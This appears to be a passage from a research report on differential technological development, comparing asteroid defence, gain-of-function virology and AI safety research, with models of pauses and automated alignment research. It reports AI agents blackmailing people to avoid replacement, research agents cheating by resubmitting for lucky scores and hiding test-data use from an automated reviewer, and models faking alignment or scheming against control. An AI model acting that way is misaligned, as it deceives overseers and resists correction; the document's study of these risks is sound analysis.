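They estimated that an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe, at least 1.5 kilometres across, hits Earth about once in 500,000 years. The odds against such an impact in the twenty-first century are therefore about 5,000 to 1. A proposed survey called Spaceguard would have found more than 95% of asteroids at least a kilometre across within 30 years, for $300 million. Astronomers would then probably know about a collision decades or centuries ahead, and engineers could develop a way to prevent it with the better technology of that time. Waiting until then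 to develop deflection technology would therefore add almost no risk.

Developing deflection early, however, would create a new danger. The most discussed method was to set off a series of nuclear explosions near the asteroid and check its orbit after each one. Anyone who could do that could also steer a harmless asteroid into Earth, which would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. Sagan and Ostro, with two other scientists, calculated that explosions totalling only about 60 megatons could put the asteroid 1991 OA on course to hit Earth in 2070. They knew of no other way for a small number of nuclear weapons to destroy global civilisation.

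Even if deflection prevented every natural impact of this size, it would lower the total risk only if the chance of someone misusing it was below 1 in 500,000 a year. Sagan thought misuse was almost certainly more likely than that, according to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*. If astronomers find 95% of the dangerous asteroids and none is on a collision course, the natural risk from asteroids over the next century falls to about a twentieth, so misuse would have to be rarer than 1 in 10 million a year.

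The survey isn't purely protective either. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 near-Earth asteroids around a kilometre across, and Sagan and Ostro expected only about one a century to pass close enough for someone to steer it into Earth. A complete survey would list about 2,000, which implies one such opportunity every five years. Astronomers would also report thousands of near misses before they found a real threat, and a frightened public might demand deflection systems before anyone needed them.

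However, a longer list of asteroids adds capability only if somebody can move them, and the danger of deflection depends partly on how complete the list is. A funder who examined the survey and deflection research separately could approve both without noticing that together they create twenty times as many chances for misuse as deflection does with the 1994 list.

Some people think the danger is overstated. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, replies to this line of argument in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. One good reason for doubt is that an asteroid makes a poor weapon. It could take years to arrive, other countries might see it coming, and a government with the necessary rockets and warheads could attack much sooner with missiles. Sagan and Ostro were more worried about mass murder than war, and pointed out that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany itself in 1945,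 but few people who want to kill indiscriminately have a space programme. Sagan and Ostro also doubted that anyone would pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away.

The claim that waiting has almost no downside is also weaker for objects that arrive with little warning. Long-period comets, which come from far beyond the planets, may account for up to a quarter of the serious hazard, and astronomers would see one only a few months before impact. Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against them would be unaffordable and add unacceptable risks. Smaller asteroids are a more serious problem for their argument. By their own figures, an asteroid about 200 metres across hits every 10,000 years on average, a 1% chance per century, and may affect the global climate. Spaceguard was not meant to find asteroids of that size.

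Planetary defence today is fairly close to what Sagan and Ostro wanted. Astronomers search for and track asteroids, and no country keeps a fleet of interceptors ready to launch. The main difference is that NASA tested deflection without waiting for a threat. In 2022 its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour. The European Space Agency planned a follow-up mission, Hera, to inspect the result in 2026.

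DART fails the strict test, since its results would help anyone who wanted to push an asteroid towards Earth or away from it. It probably passes a ten-year version of the weaker test, because an asteroid a kilometre across has about 240 times the mass of Dimorphos and a similar impact would barely move it. The survey probably passes too, but only while nobody can steer large asteroids.

### Enhancing pathogens to prepare for them

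Astronomers can study an asteroid without bringing it closer, but some virologists prepare for a dangerous virus by making one. In 2011 two research teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between humans. They had modified the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the teams wanted to identify genetic markers that health agencies could look for in wild strains.

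The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, voted unanimously in December 2011 against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the board's main reason was that the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and monitoring birds didn't justify the risk that somebody would use the details to make a weapon. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and voted for publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

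The two outputs were hard to separate because the same list of mutations could guide surveillance or misuse. Withholding it from the public would also have kept it from many of the people monitoring bird flu. The US health department's 2013 rules for funding H5N1 experiments required researchers to manage the risk of misuse, but also to expect to share their results widely so that the world could benefit.

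Those rules also required that the virus could evolve naturally. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, considers this the most important condition and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus is very unlikely to evolve naturally, preparing for it has little value, and the research programme becomes the most likely source of an outbreak.

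A simple model, made up for illustration, shows why this matters. Let p be the chance per year that nature produces the virus, q the chance per year that the research releases it through an accident or misuse, and f the fraction of deaths that the research would prevent in an outbreak. The research lowers expected deaths if

p × f > q × (1 − f)

Suppose the research would prevent 10% of deaths from a virus. If the virus has a 1% chance per year of emerging naturally, the research helps as long as the chance of release is below about 0.11% a year. If the natural chance is only 0.01%, the limit falls to about 0.001%. If the virus would never emerge naturally, any chance of release makes the research harmful. Whether an experiment is protective can therefore depend on which virus it uses.

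Scientists did not agree on the values of such numbers. In 2014 American government laboratories reported several accidents, including shipments of live anthrax that should have been inactivated. A group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had quantified the risks and benefits. An opposing group, including the leaders of both H5N1 teams, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that its results were often too unexpected to assess accurately. That reply has some merit, but it makes the benefits as uncertain as the risks.

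In October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could make exceptions for urgent work. The government also commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from the contractor Gryphon Scientific, which delivered it in 2016. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department issued new rules for deciding which of these experiments to fund. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that two of its scientific advisers found the principles reasonable but thought the review process needed strengthening. A 2024 policy dropped the requirement that nature could plausibly produce the pathogen, and Epstein regards this as a serious omission.

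The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which called for agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and for a replacement policy within 120 days. The White House missed that deadline, and by September some critics of the research feared that meaningful restrictions would never come, as the magazine Reason (2025) reported.

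The U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. It prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. It covers all biological agents instead of a fixed list. Work that might lead to one of these outcomes can still get funding if an independent body finds that it falls outside the ban.

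The decision still depends on comparing outputs, although the boundary looks sharp. Under a footnote to the definition, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and other countermeasures against the possible harm. The policy also excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. In effect, reviewers apply the weaker test of whether the hazard is negligible, because almost any work with microbes would fail the strict one.

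The ban also doesn't cover privately funded research, and extending it to that research would require further legislation or regulation. It generally doesn't prohibit designing new biological agents on a computer, but it applies once researchers propose to make one.

Critics worry more about the protective work that the policy may stop. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argued that the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said that agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026).

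The projects already on hold give the critics some support. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 projects that funders paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so a pandemic from such a project seems much less likely than one from enhanced flu. The same policy bans the creation of mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of life's usual molecules. That ban is easier to defend because nature is very unlikely to produce such an organism, so p is close to zero, and a mirror organism could in theory threaten all life on Earth.

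The National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency had set its own requirements. Agencies had until mid-November to publish guidance. In October, NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction that researchers consider at odds with the network's purpose (SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026)). Virus hunting, like an asteroid survey, produces a list of threats, but virus hunters have to handle what they find, and their samples could later be used in experiments.

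### Candidates in AI safety

Sharing research with a rival is a demanding test of whether the research is protective, because the least trusted user gets the results directly. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judged how risky it would be for countries such as the United States and China to cooperate in four areas. These were protocols (shared standards and procedures, such as a common format for reporting AI accidents), verification (checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it), infrastructure (including shared computers and software for safety research) and evaluations (tests of what a system can do).

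| Area | Advances AI capabilities worldwide | Gives a rival a relative gain | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

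Only the column on worldwide capabilities describes capability output in general. The others matter more to a government worried about a particular rival. Bucknall and colleagues present the ratings as preliminary and base them on argument rather than measurement. They don't compare the benefits of the four areas. Protocols get the best ratings because they mostly record what everyone already knows, which may also limit how much safety they add.

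Verification has the best claim to be protective among the lines that produce new technical knowledge. A method for proving how much computing a company used to train a model doesn't make the model better. It could even slow capability progress if it made countries confident enough to agree on limits. But some mathematical methods for checking that a system meets its specification could reveal properties its developers didn't know about, which might help them improve it. Inspectors in a data centre could also learn about its security, and a rival could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find such flaws.

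In the early 1960s, the United States shared a protective technology with a rival when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the coded locks on its nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The funder of a verification method might ask whether its engineers could also explain the method without revealing sensitive information.

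Evaluations of dangerous capabilities more clearly contribute to capability research. To find out whether a model could help make a weapon, testers have to get the best performance they can from it, and their techniques may also work for ordinary users. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and is now built into some reasoning models. A good test also gives anyone who wants a dangerous model a way to measure progress, and a test about biological weapons may itself contain sensitive knowledge. A low correlation between a safety test and general ability would not rule out any of these effects.

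Testers can close some of them by publishing a model's score and keeping the questions and techniques private, although other researchers would then find it harder to check the result. Bucknall and colleagues point to early work on secure computing environments in which one party can run a test without seeing the other's data. Tests for false or biased answers carry less risk than tests for weapons knowledge, so a funder shouldn't give every evaluation project the same rating.

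Interpretability fails the strict test, because the designers of the H3 architecture used its findings to improve a language model. The gain was small, so the field might still pass a weaker test for the years around 2022. A claim about the next five years is harder to support, since outsiders can't see how companies use their own unpublished findings. Within the field, a tool that detects when a model is deceiving its user seems less likely to speed up capability research than an explanation of why one design learns faster than another.

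**Theory** is the hardest to judge. Much theoretical work on alignment has no obvious use in training current models, so it will probably add little to capability over the next few years. It will probably add little to safety in that time either. To make a real system safe, a theory eventually has to explain something about how such systems learn or choose, and capability researchers could use that explanation too. A theory might therefore pass a five-year test only because it hasn't worked yet, and fail a twenty-year test if it succeeds by then.

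### Whether to keep the category

None of these lines is purely protective, which is a reason to drop the category. Calling a line protective may also discourage people from looking for spillback. For example, they may overlook how many new targets an asteroid survey would reveal because the survey seems harmless. Research that achieves nothing has no spillback, so a funder who rewards purity could end up funding ineffective work, such as standards that nobody follows.

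A more technical objection to the weaker version is that a funder must estimate a capability output to decide whether it is negligible. A funder who has that estimate can use it directly in the hazard condition, without classifying the research line.

But finding a rough upper limit often takes much less work than making an estimate. Suppose a funder ignores spillback whenever the most harm it could plausibly do is less than a tenth of the least good the project is likely to do. Using the earlier figure, in which a 1% speed-up in AI raises the hazard by 0.84%, the funder could ignore a speed-up of up to about 0.06% from a project that lowers the hazard by at least 0.5%. For a project that lowers the hazard by at least 0.05%, the limit would be only about 0.006%, so an amount of spillback that is negligible for a valuable project can be a serious objection to a weak one.

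In Gan's 18-month scenario, the 0.06% limit is about eight hours, which is too small a difference for any benchmark or interview to detect. A funder therefore has to infer the limit by asking who could use the result, what it would save them, and whether they already have something as good. Someone might be able to defend a limit of eight hours for a method that proves how much computing a training run used, but nobody could for a new way of training models on human feedback, since even the people who argued about the original method disagreed by weeks.

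Whether research lines differ enough to guide funding depends on the field. The differences are large in asteroid defence, where a survey without deflection can't hurt anyone directly, and in virology, where sequencing samples from sick birds is much less dangerous than making bird flu more transmissible. The evidence in AI is weaker. Bucknall and colleagues use only two adjacent ratings, with no numbers, for their four areas' effects on worldwide capabilities, so protocols could have half the spillback of evaluations or a hundredth of it. The ratings are some reason to prefer verification to shared infrastructure when their benefits look similar, but a funder can't use them to decide how much safety to give up for less spillback.

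The category is therefore worth keeping for deciding which projects need close examination, as long as funders drop the word "purely" and let the classification expire. A grant for a verification method could record that the funder does not expect the method to meaningfully speed up any company's AI development for five years. It could also list events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a developer using part of the method to train models. For an asteroid survey, the trigger would be a country starting to build spacecraft that can move kilometre-wide asteroids.

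## When safety research needs more capable AI

Some safety projects can't start until someone has built the kind of AI they study. A researcher studying how an AI deceives its supervisors needs one that can deceive them, whereas virologists can monitor sick birds before a pandemic strain exists. If much safety research depends on more capable AI in this way, slowing capability progress also slows safety progress, and spillback does less harm than it seems to.

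Capability can be an input to safety research in three ways:

- It can create the behaviour that researchers want to study. For example, a model can't pretend to accept its training in order to avoid being changed unless it understands that it is in training.
- It can make a method work. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them, which helps only if the systems can find each other's mistakes.
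- It can supply AI systems that do the research, by proposing training methods and running the experiments.

Some safety projects that need capable AI can use models that already exist. If a laboratory stops developing more capable models, researchers can still study every behaviour its current models show, and those models can still do research. Only work that needs a stronger model has to wait. A team that asks a funder to tolerate faster capability progress should therefore say what level of capability its project requires and whether that level already exists.

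### The laboratories' argument for frontier access

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for working on "frontier" systems, meaning the most capable of their time. The company expected many of the most serious problems to arise only in systems near human level. It also thought that some safety methods work only on large models. Examples include debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers would also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on them could provide convincing evidence of the danger.

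Anthropic accepted that doing safety research on more capable AI creates a difficult trade-off, because the research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. One way to soften this trade-off is to delay release. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It released Claude later, when the gap with the best public models had narrowed. A laboratory that holds a model back gets a frontier system to study and delays the revenue and the race with rivals that a release can bring. But it still trains people and develops methods that could advance capability.

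Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar position that year in the company's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called discussing safety and capability separately a "false dichotomy" and said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. These claims are compatible because, in the two-equation model, safety and capability rise together when b and c are positive, but the division of the budget still changes the ratio.

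But Altman's evidence is weak. A company that does most of its safety research on its best models will find that its best safety work came from them, whether or not older models would have been good enough. Both companies also sell capable models, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

### What past safety research needed

A 2026 study tested the claim on 521 AI safety papers and blog posts, most of them from 2023 to 2025. A language model was able to score 477 of them from 1 to 4, based on how much each one's central result depended on frontier capability.

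| Score | Meaning | All scored contributions | Most cited quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | The result needed no AI model (12.4%), or models behind the frontier were enough (52.0%) | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | Stronger models materially improved the work, but the central result also held below the frontier | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | The result required frontier capability or access | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Thirteen contributions make up the 2.7%. One trained OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to think through a written safety policy before answering, a result that no weaker model in the study could have shown. By contrast, an experiment in which AI agents blackmailed people to avoid being replaced scored 3. It included leading models, but DeepSeek-R1, which was behind the frontier, blackmailed in 79% of the main trials.

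Dependence varied widely between subfields. All 43 theory papers scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the interpretability papers. Among papers on evaluations, 62.5% scored 3. Work on controlling and monitoring AI systems had the largest share of frontier-dependent papers, at 8.9%, probably because a safeguard against a scheming model is hard to test on a model too weak to scheme. A funder can therefore expect a pause to hold back control research more than theory.

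Papers with authors at frontier laboratories received a score of 4 more often than other papers (6.1% against 1.1%), but these percentages represent only nine papers and three papers, respectively. Even among papers from those laboratories, nearly half scored 1 or 2.

The scores are rough. The language model's scores exactly matched the author's hand labels on five of ten papers and differed by one level on the other five, though none of those disagreements involved a score of 4. With instructions rewritten to favour frontier dependence, the model still gave a 4 to only 5 of 100 sampled papers. The finding that strict dependence was rare therefore looks solid, but the one-third share for assisted work could easily be off by several percentage points.

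This is good evidence against the claim that safety research in general has needed frontier models. It can't settle what safety research will need next, mainly because researchers publish what they can finish with the models they have, so the dataset excludes projects that required a model nobody had built. If the worst failures appear only near human level, as Anthropic expected, there would be little published work on them up to 2025, and measured dependence on frontier models would be low for that reason. The dataset also omits unpublished research inside the laboratories, where frontier-dependent work is most likely.

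What counts as "behind the frontier" also changes over time. One paper scored 2 because it used established models such as Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta released in 2023. If capability research had stopped in 2020, that paper would have lacked one of its main test subjects. Consistent with this, the share of contributions scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, when capable chat models became widely available, and hardly changed after that. Safety researchers seem to have gained a lot from one rise in capability and then mostly managed without the newest models.

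### A yield that changes with capability

The growth model can include this dependence by letting the productivity of safety research change with capability. Gan uses the equation

growth in safety knowledge per month = σ(F) × y(s)

F is capability, on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. The yield σ(F) is the knowledge that researchers gain in a month at that level when safety gets its usual share of compute. The multiplier y(s) adjusts for the actual share s and equals 1 at the usual share of 5%. In Gan's scenario

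y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

so half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute, since a laboratory also learns by watching the models it has released. Moving all capability compute to safety raises s to 55% and y to 2.16. Eleven times the compute therefore gives about twice the learning.

If the laboratory makes that move during a 12-month pause and the yield is flat at 0.086, researchers gain 12 × 0.086 × 2.16 = 2.23 units of knowledge, which removes 89% of every later hazard. The best time to pause is then at the start, because the knowledge protects against everything that follows. Gan also calculated what happens if the yield triples as F goes from 0 to 1, and if half the knowledge becomes obsolete over the same range.

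| Yield at F = 1 | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start the pause | Fall in catastrophe risk if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at F = 0 | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at F = 0 | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

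All four cases start from a 75% risk. A tripled yield alone doesn't make waiting worthwhile, because an immediate pause already removes most of the later hazard and leaves little for better research to add. Waiting helps only when early knowledge also fades, and then by 3.1 points, much less than the benefit of pausing at all. Capability also rises slowly at first in this scenario. By month 9, F has covered less than a fifth of its range, so the yield is only about a fifth higher than at the start.

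The result would change if researchers learned very little from current models. If the starting yield were a tenth as high, the immediate pause would remove only 20% of later hazards. If the yield were zero, researchers would learn nothing during the pause, which would merely expose people to the existing models for another year.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

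That comparison implies a much steeper rise than Gan's threefold one, and nobody has measured either. Amodei's view is also in slight tension with Anthropic's 2023 argument that vital research on the frontier models of the time would suffer without access to them. Both can be right if researchers learned something from those models but learn far more from today's.

A pause can wait only so long for more useful models, because those models are also more dangerous. Gan tests pauses against a ceiling on the monthly hazard, using the assumptions in the table's last row. With a ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 work. After an earlier pause, too little useful knowledge remains to protect the final models. If the pause starts later, the hazard passes the ceiling before the pause begins.

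### Whether knowledge takes time or arrives with capability

In Gan's equation, researchers need months at each level to learn anything, so going faster reduces what they learn even when the yield is rising. Suppose the yield is 0.02 units of knowledge a month for the first 12 months, while models are weak, and 0.2 a month for the next six. Researchers end with 12 × 0.02 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.44 units, 83% of it from the capable models. Going 10% faster throughout reduces the total to 1.31 units, while going 10% faster in only the first 12 months reduces it to 1.42.

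So a laboratory can prove that most of its safety knowledge depends on capable models and still be wrong to conclude that faster progress helps. The example supports spending more time with models worth studying. Speeding up the early period loses little knowledge, but it helps only if the laboratory doesn't also rush through the later period.

Faster progress has a better claim to help when protection arrives with capability itself, however early that happens. An extension of the earlier rule, worked out here, allows for this. In that rule, a project lowers risk if its addition to safety knowledge, a, is greater than v × (σt − θ), where v is the speed-up it causes and θ is the share of hazard that is state risk. The term σt is the knowledge that researchers have by the average date of the hazard. Suppose that a fraction ω of it depends on elapsed time, and that the rest appears whenever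 AI reaches a given level. A speed-up then costs researchers only the part that depends on time, so the rule becomes

a > v × (ωσt − θ)

With σt = 0.86, θ = 0.5 and ω = 0.5, the term in brackets is 0.43 − 0.5 = −0.07. A 1% speed-up therefore lowers the hazard by 0.07%, whereas it raised the hazard by 0.36% when all safety progress took time.

| ω | Effect of a 1% speed-up on hazard, t = 10 months | Effect with Gan's timing, t = 15.6 months |
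|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.36% | +0.84% |
| 0.5 | −0.07% | +0.17% |
| 0.2 | −0.33% | −0.23% |
| Value at which the sign changes | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The sign therefore depends on ω. It also depends on θ, because without state risk a speed-up can't lower the hazard at any value of ω. The algebra is the same as in the earlier adjustment for safety research that speeds up along with capability research, with 1 − ω in place of g, so a funder who uses both adjustments has to avoid counting the same benefit twice.

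Nobody has estimated ω, but the reason a project needs more capable AI gives some indication of its value. When researchers need a new model because it shows a behaviour they want to study, they still have to run experiments and find a remedy once they have it, so ω stays close to 1. When AI systems do the research, each month yields more, but the work still takes months. ω is low for methods that start working once models are good enough, such as debate, though somebody must have developed and tested the method beforehand. An argument for accelerating AI on safety grounds therefore needs such methods to make up around half of safety progress, and the laboratories' 2023 statements don't show that they do.

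A value such as −0.07% is also far too close to zero to justify funding acceleration, because a small error in any of the inputs would change its sign. The rule assumes that everything speeds up together, so it doesn't show whether some particular capabilities are worth advancing deliberately.

### Using the time that restraint buys

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argued in 2026 for restraining capability when safety requires it. He argued that making each generation of AI safe takes time, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too few and too slow for the hardest versions of the problem, so a pause that banned all use of advanced AI could waste much of the extra time. He wants any restrictions to leave room for automated safety research, with enough compute and access to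 sufficiently capable models.

Carlsmith prefers standards that apply at each new level of capability to one long pause followed by a return to racing. Such standards fit well if safety research yields more as models become more capable, since researchers would have time to study each generation and could move to the next if they had nothing more to learn from the current one.

Waiting also carries risks. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from sources other than AI, and a 0.75% yearly risk of death for each living person. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, a further year of delay must lower the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. Carlsmith expects this reduction to be easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

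Gan's model can't independently support that expectation, even though pauses in the model easily exceed the threshold, because it assumes that a pause has a large benefit. Gan obtained the yield of 0.086 by assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

Some advocates of restraint reject automated alignment research. As Carlsmith recounts, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think current human intelligence isn't enough to solve alignment. They would stop AI development and use the time to make people smarter. Safety research would then depend on progress in biology, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade.

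A pause that long would be hard to maintain. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that the amount required halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. This progress would probably slow if fewer people worked on it, but automated research could speed it up. A government that lets laboratories use AI for safety research during a pause has to check that they aren't also using it to make training more efficient.

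### AI systems as safety researchers

Researchers have begun to test how much automated research can contribute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, one at a time, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), invented claims, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

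Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests, using

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions across the tests. That mean is zero if any one score does not improve, so they couldn't succeed by fixing one test and neglecting the others. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

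The best methods reduced all ten failures. The resulting models also beat the untrained model on a safety test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the improved models did better on almost every failure.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. These researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help. The agents cost about $4 an hour each in model fees, so a full run of five agents would cost about $960, not counting the chips. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so each idea cost up to $1,200.

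The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The result is better evidence that agents can easily search through many methods than that they have better ideas than people.

The experiment needed a capable AI to do the research but not a capable AI to study, two requirements that people often conflate. For failures that small models already show, a funder can support this kind of safety research with existing systems. But small models may not show the failures that matter most. A remedy for sycophancy in a model with 2 billion parameters is weak evidence about how to prevent deliberate scheming in a frontier model.

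Spillback is harder to judge from the results. The capability tests could disqualify a method for lowering a model's ability but not for raising it, so the experiment gives no estimate of the methods' capability output. The arrangement isn't specific to safety either, since somebody could give the same agents mathematics tests to maximise. If capability researchers benefit from automation as much as safety researchers do, stronger AI labour raises σ but also leaves fewer months to use it.

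The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they caught cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, and some used test data and hid this from the automated reviewer. Good tests and isolated data limited the damage. Many harder alignment problems have no such tests, and a flawed result could mislead the people relying on it.

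Progress on those problems requires judgement about which research is worth doing, and models have so far been poor at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Its 92 pairs come from cases where researchers felt strongly after discussing their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, sampling error alone gives a range of about 50% to 70%, so the model may have been barely better than chance.

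Disagreeing with experts isn't always a mistake, and human ideas gave Chen and colleagues' agents no advantage. A related test, *IdeaTaste* (2026), compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The models had seen only the literature up to 2025. They often picked the same problems as the humans but rarely the same concrete approaches. When expert reviewers rated both without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals fell furthest behind on their chance of success. AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that the models weren't finding opportunities that people had missed. The proposals were for AI research in general, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

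Models therefore still seem to be worse than experienced researchers at judging safety research, at least on the first test designed to measure this. For failures that somebody can already measure, progress is now limited by a shortage of good tests rather than of research labour. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from optimising against a single test didn't generalise, and they expect people to keep choosing or building the tests. A funder can pay for that work without waiting for a stronger model.

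## Whether to advance selected capabilities for the sake of safety

If models are poor at judging safety research, somebody could train them to judge it better. Several researchers now propose applying differential technological development to the skills of a single AI system, improving the skills that safety research lacks while raising general ability as little as possible. They most often mention conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check, so people have to rely on argument. Examples include most questions in ethics and the question of whether a safeguard would still work on a far more capable system. Such a project would pursue a capability gain deliberately, whereas most dual-output research produces one as a by-product.

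### The capability profile that safety work needs

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out a detailed version of this argument in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). They expect competition to push developers into handing most safety research and strategy to AI systems. They would much prefer to have more time first, but if the handover has to be rushed, they want it to go to a system only slightly more capable than the job requires, because a more capable one is more likely to scheme and harder to control if it does.

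That system has to be able to automate AI research, but also to work on messy conceptual problems, anticipate safety failures and make sound strategic decisions when feedback is poor. Greenblatt and Stastny think the level of top human experts is a reasonable target. Companies will develop the first ability for commercial reasons, but they have less reason to develop the others. AI could therefore become very dangerous before it can do safety research unaided.

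Suppose AI would become able to seize control in month 30 and able to do all safety research in month 33. A project that moved the first date one month earlier and the second six months earlier would reverse the order, leaving two months for the safety research. Greenblatt and Stastny admit the drawback of such a project, writing that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". They mostly advise against making models more useful in general, which would clearly speed up AI progress.

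The methods proposed for advancing selected capabilities are more targeted. A team could collect expert judgements, or train models on tasks that need skills similar to the one it wants but can be scored, such as forecasting. It could also test which kinds of training carry over to the desired skill, although capability researchers would like to know that too.

The plan also depends on developers using the improved skills to hand over to a weaker system. A developer that instead trains the largest model it can until a fixed date would get a system that is just as capable as it would otherwise have been, and better at strategy.

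### Forethought's version for governments

In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the research organisation Forethought applies the idea to an international AI project. Many proposals would give such a project control of all frontier training. Forethought would limit the monopoly to training runs that are both above a compute threshold and aimed at especially dangerous abilities, namely automating AI research or chip design, and producing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train other large models.

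Governments would meanwhile pay for helpful abilities through grants, prizes or promises to buy. Forethought's list includes AI that forecasts, analyses policy, reasons about ethical problems and finds treaties that benefit both sides. A country might even want its rivals to have some of these abilities.

Greenblatt and Stastny's system must be able to automate AI research, which is the ability Forethought considers most worrying. Forethought's tools would help people make decisions, so a funder can support them without accepting a handover. The tools would achieve less if people were too slow even with help.

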